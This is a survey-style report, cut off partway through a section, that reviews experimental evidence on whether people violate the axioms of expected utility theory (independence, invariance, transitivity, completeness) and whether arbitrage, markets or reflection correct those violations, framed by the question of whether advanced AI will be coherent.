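# Human violations of expected utility theory and the argument that advanced AI will be coherent

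## Which rules of rational choice do people break?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. Economists and philosophers have used it since the 1940s, both as a standard of good choice and as a description of how people choose. Since the 1950s, experimenters have found cases where people violate it. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to obey the theory, because an agent that violates it can end up paying money for nothing, and capable agents should learn to avoid that. People seem to be a counterexample, since they run companies and prove theorems while choosing inconsistently. The strength of this counterexample depends partly on which rules people break and how sure we can be that they break them.

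### The theory and its axioms

In this literature, a lottery is any option that gives stated outcomes with stated probabilities. A coin toss for $100 is a lottery, and so is a certain $50, whose probability is 1. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the lottery with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. For the coin toss, that sum is 0.5 × u($100) + 0.5 × u($0). The agent may assign any utilities, so it can hate risk or care only about stamps.

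The theory does constrain the pattern of preferences. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions, the axioms, chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018) gives a later version of the axioms that is easier to work with. Completeness means that for any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity, a technical condition, rules out sudden jumps in preference. Independence means that an agent who prefers p to q also prefers a mixture of p with any third lottery r to the same mixture of q with r. In symbols, for any α strictly between 0 and 1, the agent prefers p to q exactly when it prefers αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r. Under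 the closely related sure-thing principle, the agent ignores any event in which both options pay the same.

Another condition, invariance, usually goes unstated. It requires that preferences not depend on how someone describes the options or asks about them. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) ranked the conditions by their appeal as rules of reason. They put invariance at the top because everyone accepted it, independence (which they called cancellation) at the bottom because many theorists had rejected it, and transitivity between them.

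In this report, an agent is coherent if it satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. A violation is a pattern of choices that breaks an axiom, whether or not the chooser would call it a mistake.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) already called well known. Suppose Ann has A, and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. So she pays a dollar to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. She now has A again and three dollars less, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

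### Allais and independence

The French economist Maurice Allais aimed his 1952 counterexample at independence. It consists of two choices, A against B and C against D. The easiest way to see the structure is to imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs. (Textbooks usually change the prizes to $1 million and $5 million.)

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
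|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Allais held that very prudent people take A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel much the same while the prizes do not. Write u(100) for the utility of 100 million francs, and so on. The two preferences then give:

A over B: u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

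D over C: 0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

No assignment of utilities satisfies both lines, as the table shows, so even extreme caution cannot make the pattern consistent with expected utility theory. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both options, so by the sure-thing principle it should not affect the choice. Without that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

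Mongin points out that choosing A and D violates independence only if one treats B as equivalent to a two-stage lottery that gives an 11% chance of a ticket paying 500 million with probability 10/11, and an 89% chance of 100 million. Someone who doesn't consider the one-stage and two-stage versions equivalent could choose A and D and still accept independence. Mongin also corrects the usual history of the example. Allais meant it as an argument about what a rational person may choose, and the profession began to treat it mainly as an experimental refutation only in the late 1970s.

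The Allais paradox has held up in replications, but researchers have recently disputed what the replications show. The dispute has focused on a closely related pattern, the common ratio effect. Many people prefer a sure 16 francs to an 80% chance of 21, yet prefer a 20% chance of 21 to a 25% chance of 16, although the second pair is just the first with every probability divided by four. In 2024 McGranaghan and colleagues pointed out that random mistakes could produce this pattern. Dividing the probabilities also shrinks the difference in utility between the options, so a person whose preferences follow expected utility theory will make more mistakes in the second pair than in the first, and those mistakes will tend to look like the common ratio effect. When they asked people to put a value on each lottery instead of choosing, they found little sign of the effect.

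In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues accepted the criticism of the older data and collected new data to address it. In Zurich, 115 students chose from each of 18 pairs of lotteries 11 times while a computer timed them. People choose faster when they have a stronger preference, so mistaken choices tend to be slow, and the timing helps to distinguish them from real preferences. The method identified a definite preference in almost 90% of cases, and the common ratio effect and Allais's own pattern were both frequent among those preferences. Many people therefore really do break the independence rule, at least on pairs like these.

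### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The second finding is harder to defend as a taste. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. One bet in each pair offered a very good chance of a modest win and the other a modest chance of a large one. A typical pair, in points that players later exchanged for money, was:

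Safer bet: 35/36 chance to win 400, 1/36 chance to lose 100. Expected value (35 × 400 − 100)/36 ≈ 386.

Long shot: 11/36 chance to win 1,600, 25/36 chance to lose 150. Expected value (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150)/36 ≈ 385.

Subjects first chose between the two bets. Later, they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the first experiment, which used similar bets in imaginary dollars, 127 of 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. According to an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student from a later round chose the safer bet above three times in a row. He priced it at 400 each time, and priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

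Carelessness does not explain the pattern. If people were merely unreliable, they should have made the opposite reversal (choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher) about as often. In the first experiment, 42.5% of all responses were the predicted reversal and 3.1% were the opposite one. A third experiment had only 14 subjects, but they received long instructions, stated each answer three times and played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. Six of them always reversed and five sometimes did.

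Economists were slow to believe in these reversals. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott reran the experiment with better controls, and the reversals persisted. They tried to rule out weak incentives, confusion, indifference between the bets, a habit of asking high prices as in bargaining, and the possibility that subjects behave oddly because they know the experimenters are psychologists.

This pattern can be read as a violation of either transitivity or invariance. On the first reading, the person's preferences form a cycle: they prefer the safer bet to the long shot, value the long shot at 550 points, prefer 550 points to 400, and value the safer bet at 400. On the second, their choices and prices are each consistent, but they rank the bets differently when asked for a price than when asked to choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic favoured the second reading, and suggested that people who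 name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little. In the first experiment, people priced long shots an average of $3.56 above their expected value and safer bets 7 cents below theirs.

Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished between the two explanations of preference reversal in 1990 by adding a sure sum between a person's two prices. Someone who takes the sure sum over the long shot has overpriced the long shot. Someone who takes the long shot over the sure sum, and the sure sum over the safer bet, has cyclic preferences, because they also chose the safer bet over the long shot. About a tenth of reversals were cycles, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for roughly two thirds. So preference reversal is mostly evidence that people violate invariance, though it is often cited as proof that their preferences are intransitive.

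### Two descriptions of one choice

Framing experiments test invariance directly. Tversky and Kahneman report a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read survival figures. Of every 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and recovery, 68 lived at least a year and 34 lived at least five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. A second group read the same statistics as deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. The framing effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

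Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of respondents preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22% preferred the first programme, now described as one under which 400 people would die.

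A common objection is that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. "200 people will be saved" leaves open whether others might survive too. A doctor who chooses to talk about deaths may be hinting that the deaths are what matters, and a respondent who takes the hint is interpreting the doctor sensibly, not being inconsistent. The ambiguity is little problem for the lung cancer study, where the figures account for all 100 patients either way, but such hints are hard to rule out in any experiment of this form.

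It has less purchase on another problem from the same paper, in which 150 people made two choices at once:

First choice: (A) a sure gain of $240, or (B) a 25% chance to gain $1,000.

Second choice: (C) a sure loss of $750, or (D) a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

Most people took the sure gain (A) and gambled on the loss (D), and 73% chose both. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C, which 3% chose, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people these totals, everyone picked the better combination. Nothing in the original wording suggested preferring the worse total, and respondents chose it because they failed to add the options together. The result is also a problem for anyone who hopes to save expected utility theory by weakening it, because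 nobody wants to give up invariance.

### Are some people's preferences circular?

Transitivity has the longest-running dispute. Tversky set out to produce cycles on purpose, with five gambles. Each paid the stated amount with the stated probability and otherwise nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
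| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Subjects saw the probabilities only as black sectors on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky guessed that some people would take the bigger payoff when the chances looked about the same, and the better chance when they differed noticeably. These people would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, because each gamble pays 25 cents more than the next. But the chances of winning a and e differ visibly, so they would prefer e to a, and their preferences would form a cycle. Psychologists call such a rule a lexicographic semiorder.

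Tversky gave eighteen Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight who showed signs of intransitive preferences. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. The first subject preferred a to b on 75% of trials, b to c on 85%, c to d on 80% and d to e on 85%, but e to a on 85%. Six of the eight had a cycle like this in their majority choices. Because Tversky had selected both the gambles and the subjects, the results do not show that people are intransitive in general, and he did not claim that they do.

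He did not think the rule was foolish, either. It saves effort, and it works as long as "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods", though his experiment was designed to do exactly that. He also proved that the problem is wider than this one rule. If people compare options on three or more features, one feature at a time, and then add up the advantages, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if they weigh every difference in proportion to its size.

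People do not always choose the same way twice, which makes Tversky's data hard to interpret. He counted a person as preferring x to y if the person chose x more than half the time, and tested whether these majority preferences formed a cycle. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong statistical distribution for the test. With the right one, only one of the violations was significant. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over the previous 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

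Regenwetter and colleagues had a deeper objection, which they illustrated with a student who offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places three times a week. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle. But she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the place nearer to her classroom. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, and the cycle appears only when her choices are combined across days.

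A fair test therefore has to ask whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. Write P(x,y) for the share of trials on which a person chooses x over y. If every single choice comes from some transitive ranking, then the triangle inequality must hold:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The advisor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second advisor in the story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majority choices are transitive, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above 1, so no schedule of classrooms could produce these percentages.

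When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight subjects, only one failed it significantly. The first subject, whose majority choices form a cycle, broke six of the inequalities, but by margins small enough to be chance. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as movie rentals. One student failed on both cash sets, and no one failed on the prizes. They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preference. But passing the test shows only that transitive rankings could have produced the choices, and they conceded that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

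Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, pointed out that people with transitive preferences can also violate the triangle inequality if they make mistakes. Someone who always ranks x above y above z might choose wrongly 5% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 25% of the time on x against z. The sum would then be 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. Because choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish such mistakes from nontransitive preferences, they added response times, assuming, as in the Allais work, that stronger preferences produce faster choices. They count a preference for x over y as revealed only if, for every time limit t, the person chose x within t at least as often as y. They proved that if this condition holds all the way around a cycle, and strictly for at least one pair, no transitive preference in a very broad class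 of models could have generated the data, whatever form the noise takes.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 subjects. Where the method revealed every preference around a potential cycle, the preferences were circular in an average of 19% of cases in the first experiment and 14% in the second. In the typical cycle, as in Tversky's, people accepted a series of small trades and then undid them in one large trade. The researchers' claim that this settles the debate seems a little strong. The theorem concerns a person's true distribution of choices and response times, which they had to estimate from a limited number of repetitions (20 per pair in the smaller experiment), so chance may have produced some of the cycles. The result also depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger, which is well supported as a tendency but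 has to hold quite strictly here.

Later studies have done little to settle the dispute. Birnbaum (2010) tested the family of rules that Tversky had in mind and found few people whose choices fitted any of them. Birnbaum later reanalysed a different set of apparent cycles, from a 2018 experiment by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the reanalysis as explaining the cycles by errors and shifting preferences, while Butler (2023), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, says that it generally supports the original evidence. On balance, some people probably do have circular preferences over gambles designed to elicit them, but the evidence that people break transitivity is much weaker than the evidence that they break independence or invariance.

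Almost none of these experiments can test completeness, because subjects had to pick one option on every trial and could not answer "neither" or "I can't say". A person with no preference between two gambles still had to choose, and the data do not distinguish that choice from one that reflects a preference. Regenwetter and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that everyone has a strict ranking of gambles that trade a little money against a little probability. Forcing people without such a ranking to choose can also create artificial cycles, because majority choices easily form a cycle by chance when each choice is close to fifty-fifty. Letting subjects declare indifference would only partly help, because being indifferent is different from being unable to compare. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever comes with an extra dollar, but the dollar may not settle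 the choice for someone who cannot compare them.

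## Do the violations survive when they cost money?

Someone who chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot is, in theory, easy to exploit. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) give an example in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* A woman prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5, but would rather play the safer bet. A trader sells her the long shot for $5, then offers to swap it for the safer bet, which she accepts because she prefers it. The trader then buys the safer bet from her for $3. She agreed to every step and again owns no bets, but she has lost $2, the difference between her two prices. Economists call this kind of trading arbitrage. The student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed lost 149 points in an imaginary version of it.

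Few researchers have tested whether people stop when this is done to them with real money. Arkes and colleagues searched 1,036 articles on preference reversal and related violations of invariance and found only four that tested whether reversals cost people anything. All four used arbitrage.

### Trading against reversals

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran the earliest of these experiments in 1985. As Braga describes in *Preference Reversal* (2003), subjects chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and later repeated both tasks. The experimenters had told one group that they might make any trade consistent with a subject's answers, but had not mentioned a money pump. After the first run, they used every reversal in this group to take the subject through one losing cycle of trades.

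The average number of reversals in the exploited group fell from 2.42 to 1.60 out of a possible six. The average gap between the two prices, which is what a reversal costs, fell from $3.27 to $1.77. In the group without arbitrage, reversals fell from 1.89 to 1.68 and the gap from $4.79 to $3.41. Arbitrage seems to have helped, but the exploited group began with more reversals and ended with about as many as the other group. That may be why Arkes and colleagues say the experiment reduced the cost of reversals but not their number.

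Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) taught the lesson more directly. Their 83 subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet they preferred, and put a price on each. If the preference and prices conflicted, they went through a cycle of trades that lost them money, then repeated the same pair until their answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 cycles to stop. By the third and last pair, 40 people had lost money at least once, and only one of them reversed on that pair, compared with six of the 43 who had never lost any. The numbers are small, but those 43 had already given consistent answers on two pairs without any prompting, so one would have expected them to reverse less often than the others.

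Braga makes the fair objection that the subjects in this experiment never played the bets, so only inconsistent answers could affect their earnings. They learned to avoid the pump, but may not have learned what the bets were worth to them.

*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) looked at what people change under arbitrage and whether the change carries over to other tasks. The reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of arbitrage and dropped below 5% after the ninth. People mainly lowered their price for the long shot rather than switching bets, which fits the earlier finding that most reversals come from overpricing the long shot. The correction also carried over to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could lose money.

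In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren (2007), all but 2 of 54 participants had stopped reversing after three rounds of arbitrage. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point to two further results from this experiment. Explaining the money pump with hypothetical examples also reduced reversals, even though subjects lost no real money. And subjects later put lower prices on low-probability lotteries in tasks unrelated to reversals. They may have learned that they overprice such lotteries in general, or they may have learned a cruder rule, that high prices lead to losses, which they would have followed even where a high price was right.

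### Markets without a money pump

In ordinary markets, no one picks out one person's inconsistencies and charges for them. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tested whether trading alone would be enough to remove such inconsistencies. They had groups of five people sell the same bet in five auctions in a row. The person who asked for the least sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price, and the other four played it.

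In the first auction, with real money at stake, subjects who preferred the safer bet priced the long shot higher in 75% of cases. By the fifth auction, they did so in 28%. The opposite reversal, among subjects who preferred the long shot, rose from 8% to 33%. The remaining reversals looked like random error. When subjects priced the bets individually instead of in an auction, the usual imbalance between the two kinds of reversal remained after five rounds.

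Loomes and colleagues offer an explanation for the disappearing reversals that doesn't require people to discover their real preferences by trading. In what they call shaping, people who are unsure what something is worth move their valuations toward the last price they saw. Suppose five people ask $3, $4, $6, $7 and $9 for the long shot. The second-lowest ask sets the price at $4, so if everyone moves toward that price, three people will ask for less next time and only one will ask for more. Asks for the safer bet, which pays $4 at most, are much closer together, so shaping hardly changes them. The average ask for the long shot therefore falls toward that for the safer bet, and reversals disappear. Cox and Grether's subjects did adjust their asks toward earlier prices.

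One way to test for shaping is to change the rule that sets the price. Loomes and colleagues cite an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) in which groups of ten repeatedly traded coffee mugs. Buyers raised their bids over time and sellers lowered their asks when the second-ranked offer set the price, but both did the opposite when the ninth-ranked offer set it. The mugs were the same under both rules, so the two markets can't both have been leading people toward what a mug was worth to them.

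In their own experiment, Loomes and colleagues used the median price, which does not pull the typical valuation up or down. They had 175 students bid for, and offer to sell, a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4, six times each. This is how many people reversed in the first and last rounds:

| Reversal | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, usual direction | 49 | 42 |
| Selling, opposite direction | 10 | 19 |
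| Buying, usual direction | 39 | 41 |
| Buying, opposite direction | 10 | 12 |

So total reversals did not decline, although the same people in the same auctions did bring their buying and selling prices closer together. At first they demanded £1.46 more on average to sell the long shot than they would pay to buy it, and by the end only £0.53 more. Loomes and colleagues suggest that this is because people who misunderstand how to bid in an auction miss good trades or make bad ones, but get no such feedback when they price one bet too high relative to another.

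In an experiment published in 2009 by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common. The researchers attributed this to a feature of their procedure. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that trading simply removes mistakes.

Seeing how the bets turn out may matter more than the market. Most of Cox and Grether's subjects played the bet after every auction, and a long shot usually loses. Braga notes that the size of the possible loss affected people's later asking prices but not their first ones. In the experiment by Loomes and colleagues, nobody played a bet until the end. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, eliminated reversals without arbitrage by letting subjects watch the lotteries play out before they decided. *The "Play-Out"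 Effect and Preference Reversals* reports a similar effect even when the outcomes did not change what subjects earned. Stable preferences plus random error could explain the answers once the experimenters played out the gambles, but not when the gambles were purely hypothetical.

### Higher stakes and professional traders

Paying people according to their decisions does not reliably reduce the violations. In Grether and Plott's 1979 experiment, subjects who chose the safer of two bets put a higher price on the other bet 56% of the time when they were paid a fixed fee, and 70% of the time when they played for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same kind of reversal among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. However, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed existing data and found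 that incentives which reward honest answers bring choices and prices closer together. They argue that, with such incentives, a model of stable preferences plus error fits the data as well as any model could.

Peter Bohm (1994) tested larger sums by asking finance students and bank employees in Sweden to compare 1,000 kronor (about $200) in three months with 1,200 kronor in fifteen months. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. When 32 students bid for real payments, only 15% of those who chose the earlier payment did so, and the opposite reversal was about as common. The people answering hypothetically also knew finance, so expertise alone did not prevent the reversals. But the study used delayed payments rather than gambles, and the real-money group was small.

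The best evidence on how experience affects Allais-type choices comes from John List and Michael Haigh, who compared traders at the Chicago Board of Trade with college students. One choice was between $7 for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of $7, a 20% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of nothing. The other was between a 25% chance of $7 and a 20% chance of $10. The second pair is the first with a 75% chance of $7 removed from both options, as in Allais's own example. Some choices in both groups followed the Allais pattern, though fewer did among the traders.

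According to *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles*, the two groups behaved almost identically when they faced each pair separately. They differed when they faced both pairs together and only one would pay out. The traders treated this as a single combined gamble, while the students treated the pairs as separate. So trading experience may mainly help people notice how their decisions combine. The prizes were also tiny for a professional trader, and the experiment provides little evidence about what traders do with millions.

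List's studies of sports card traders also gave mixed results. Loomes and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices in these studies was smallest among the most experienced traders. But List also found professional dealers making a "more is less" mistake, valuing a larger bundle less than a smaller one it contained.

### What does incoherence cost in ordinary life?

Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that incoherence harms people and found very little. Among 107 articles on money pumps and related arguments, they found no case of anyone continually exploiting a person's intransitive choices. The only evidence they found of harm from framing effects came from some negotiation exercises in which the number of deals could count toward business students' grades. They also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less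 accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and only one of the new ones seemed worth a closer look. In an experiment by Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011), people who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time even earned more on average than those who did not.

They add that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none. Many researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, and others may have looked, found nothing and not published. Their result also does not cover Allais, because under "independence" they looked for a different rule, that adding a third option should not reverse a preference between the first two. And a violation can cost money without a trader to exploit it. Most people in Tversky and Kahneman's two-choice problem picked a combination that left them $10 worse off than another available combination, whatever happened.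 Someone who asks too much for a long shot may lose money even less visibly, by turning down offers they would have been glad to take.

Arkes and colleagues also argue that the best behaviour can itself be intransitive. Their example, from Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), is an animal trying to survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, burns one unit in each period, and starves if it runs out. It can feed in these patches:

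| Patch | Chance of finding 2 units of energy | Chance of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal does best by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C. C is better than B because it has more food and is no more dangerous. The other two choices make sense if the same pair of patches stays available all winter. In A, the animal finds one unit per period on average, exactly what it burns, so a long enough run of bad luck will starve it. If the only alternative is B, where it gains 0.1 units per period, it recovers slowly and needs to keep its reserves nearly full. If the alternative is C, where it gains 0.5 units per period, it recovers quickly and can stay safely in A until its reserves fall below 15.

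The animal always picks whatever gives it the best chance of surviving, given its reserves and where else it can feed, so its choices are not really circular. A trader could not exploit it by offering all three patches, because it would then ignore B and move between A and C. Arkes and colleagues are right that one cannot judge an agent's choices without knowing its goals and circumstances. But this is a weak argument against coherence, because the animal maximizes expected utility once the description of its options includes everything that affects its survival.

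Their point about learning is stronger. People correct preference reversals quickly when someone exploits them openly, but hardly anyone meets such a trader. Loomes and colleagues remark that in everyday life transparent money pumps are mostly confidence tricks, and that people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. Such a rule keeps people safe from this kind of trader even if their preferences remain inconsistent. Professional arbitrage keeps prices in line in financial markets, but it affects ordinary shoppers only indirectly. People also get far less practice at buying houses or choosing jobs than at buying coffee, although an inconsistent choice about a house or job could cost them far more.

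## Do people correct the violations on reflection?

In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, Maurice Allais put his two choices to the American statistician Leonard Savage. Savage had come to present his axioms for expected utility theory, one of which is a precise version of the sure-thing principle. Savage chose as Allais expected, which violated that axiom.

*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs how Savage then changed his mind. He restated the options as the 100-ticket draw shown earlier and set aside tickets 12 to 100, because both options in a pair pay the same on those tickets. On the remaining 11 tickets, both pairs offered the same choice between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept his first choice and reversed his second. He wrote that he had "corrected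 an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answers. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable and needed no correction.

This report counts a violation as a mistake if the person would revise it once someone pointed it out. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed much the same test for rationality, on which behaviour is rational for you if you don't want to change it after seeing it analysed. Savage made a mistake by that test, but Dietrich and colleagues argue that his case doesn't justify calling other people's violations errors. When Savage looked at the tickets and consulted his own taste, he found it natural to ignore the tickets that made no difference. He didn't ignore them just because an axiom told him to. Someone who doesn't find that natural may have no mistake to correct.

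### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 subjects make a pair of Allais-type choices and then read an argument against what they had done. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Everyone then chose again, and breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. However, the sample was small and the money was imaginary.

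Almost half a century later, researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. Before reading the arguments, 60 of them (41%) broke the sure-thing principle. About half of those 60 took the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, as Allais recommended, and the rest did the opposite. After reading the arguments, 61 people broke the principle, but 50 of them followed Allais's pattern and only 11 the opposite one.

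Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it (53%) to follow the principle. Allais's argument persuaded 31 of the 87 who read it (36%) to adopt his pattern. The researchers considered Allais's argument more persuasive because 31 people moved from consistent choices to his pattern and only 16 moved the other way. That comparison is misleading because many more people could have moved toward Allais's pattern than away from it. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people started with his pattern, so Savage's argument converted 38% to 48% of them, which is no worse than Allais's 36%.

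People gave up the opposite pattern more readily than Allais's. Savage's argument persuaded at least 59% of those who started with that pattern to switch. Nobody has offered a good reason for it, so it makes sense that people more often treated it as a mistake.

Slovic and Tversky also ran a second experiment, in which people read the arguments for and against independence before choosing. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that the subjects rated the argument against independence as more compelling, but most then made choices that fit expected utility theory. So the arguments people say they like may not reliably predict what they will do.

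### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, each axiom as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, people decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 lottery choices, chosen by the experimenters to tempt them into violations. Finally, they saw every conflict between their choices and a rule they had wanted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

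Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the rule, mentioned earlier, that a third option should not reverse a preference between the first two. A diner who orders fish from a menu of fish, steak and soup should not switch to steak because the soup has run out. Despite its name, this rule is different from the independence axiom. Dominance requires people to choose one lottery over another if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning at least that much, and a better chance for some sums.

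| Rule | Wanted it | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(In the remaining conflicts, people changed their choices in some other way.)

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, 75% of the people who wanted their choices to satisfy the independence axiom violated it at least once. They then changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, but most often they did neither. Across all six axioms, people changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards.

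The experiment also included the opposite of each axiom, to test whether people would accept any rule they were offered. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about 10% of people wanted these rules, but those who did could revise choices that conflicted with them, and their revisions provide a baseline.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, used that baseline to reanalyse the data one axiom at a time. They found that people changed their choices to fit the axiom reliably more often than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For independence, the rates in the original data were 34% for the axiom and 24% for its opposite, but the second figure came from only 29 conflicts, so the sample may just have been too small. However, Nielsen and Rehbeck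 had also run an online experiment on independence with 500 people, in which both rates were 31%.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. The average correction rate was 21% for the rule and 7% for its opposite, so the difference held up, though few people corrected anything. They did not collect new data on transitivity, so the evidence there still comes from 41 conflicts in the original study. They also note that in two of the original study's three transitivity tests, one option was clearly better, so a violation was probably a lapse of attention, which is easy to recognize and fix.

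### Do people break the rules on purpose?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design exaggerated the appeal of the axioms. They thought that showing absurd rules alongside the axioms made the axioms more attractive, and nothing in the experiment showed people why they might want to break a rule. People who rejected a rule at the start also had no chance to reconsider the choices that broke it.

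One possible reason to break a rule is regret. Herweg and colleagues illustrate it with three lotteries that depend on the same random draw:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

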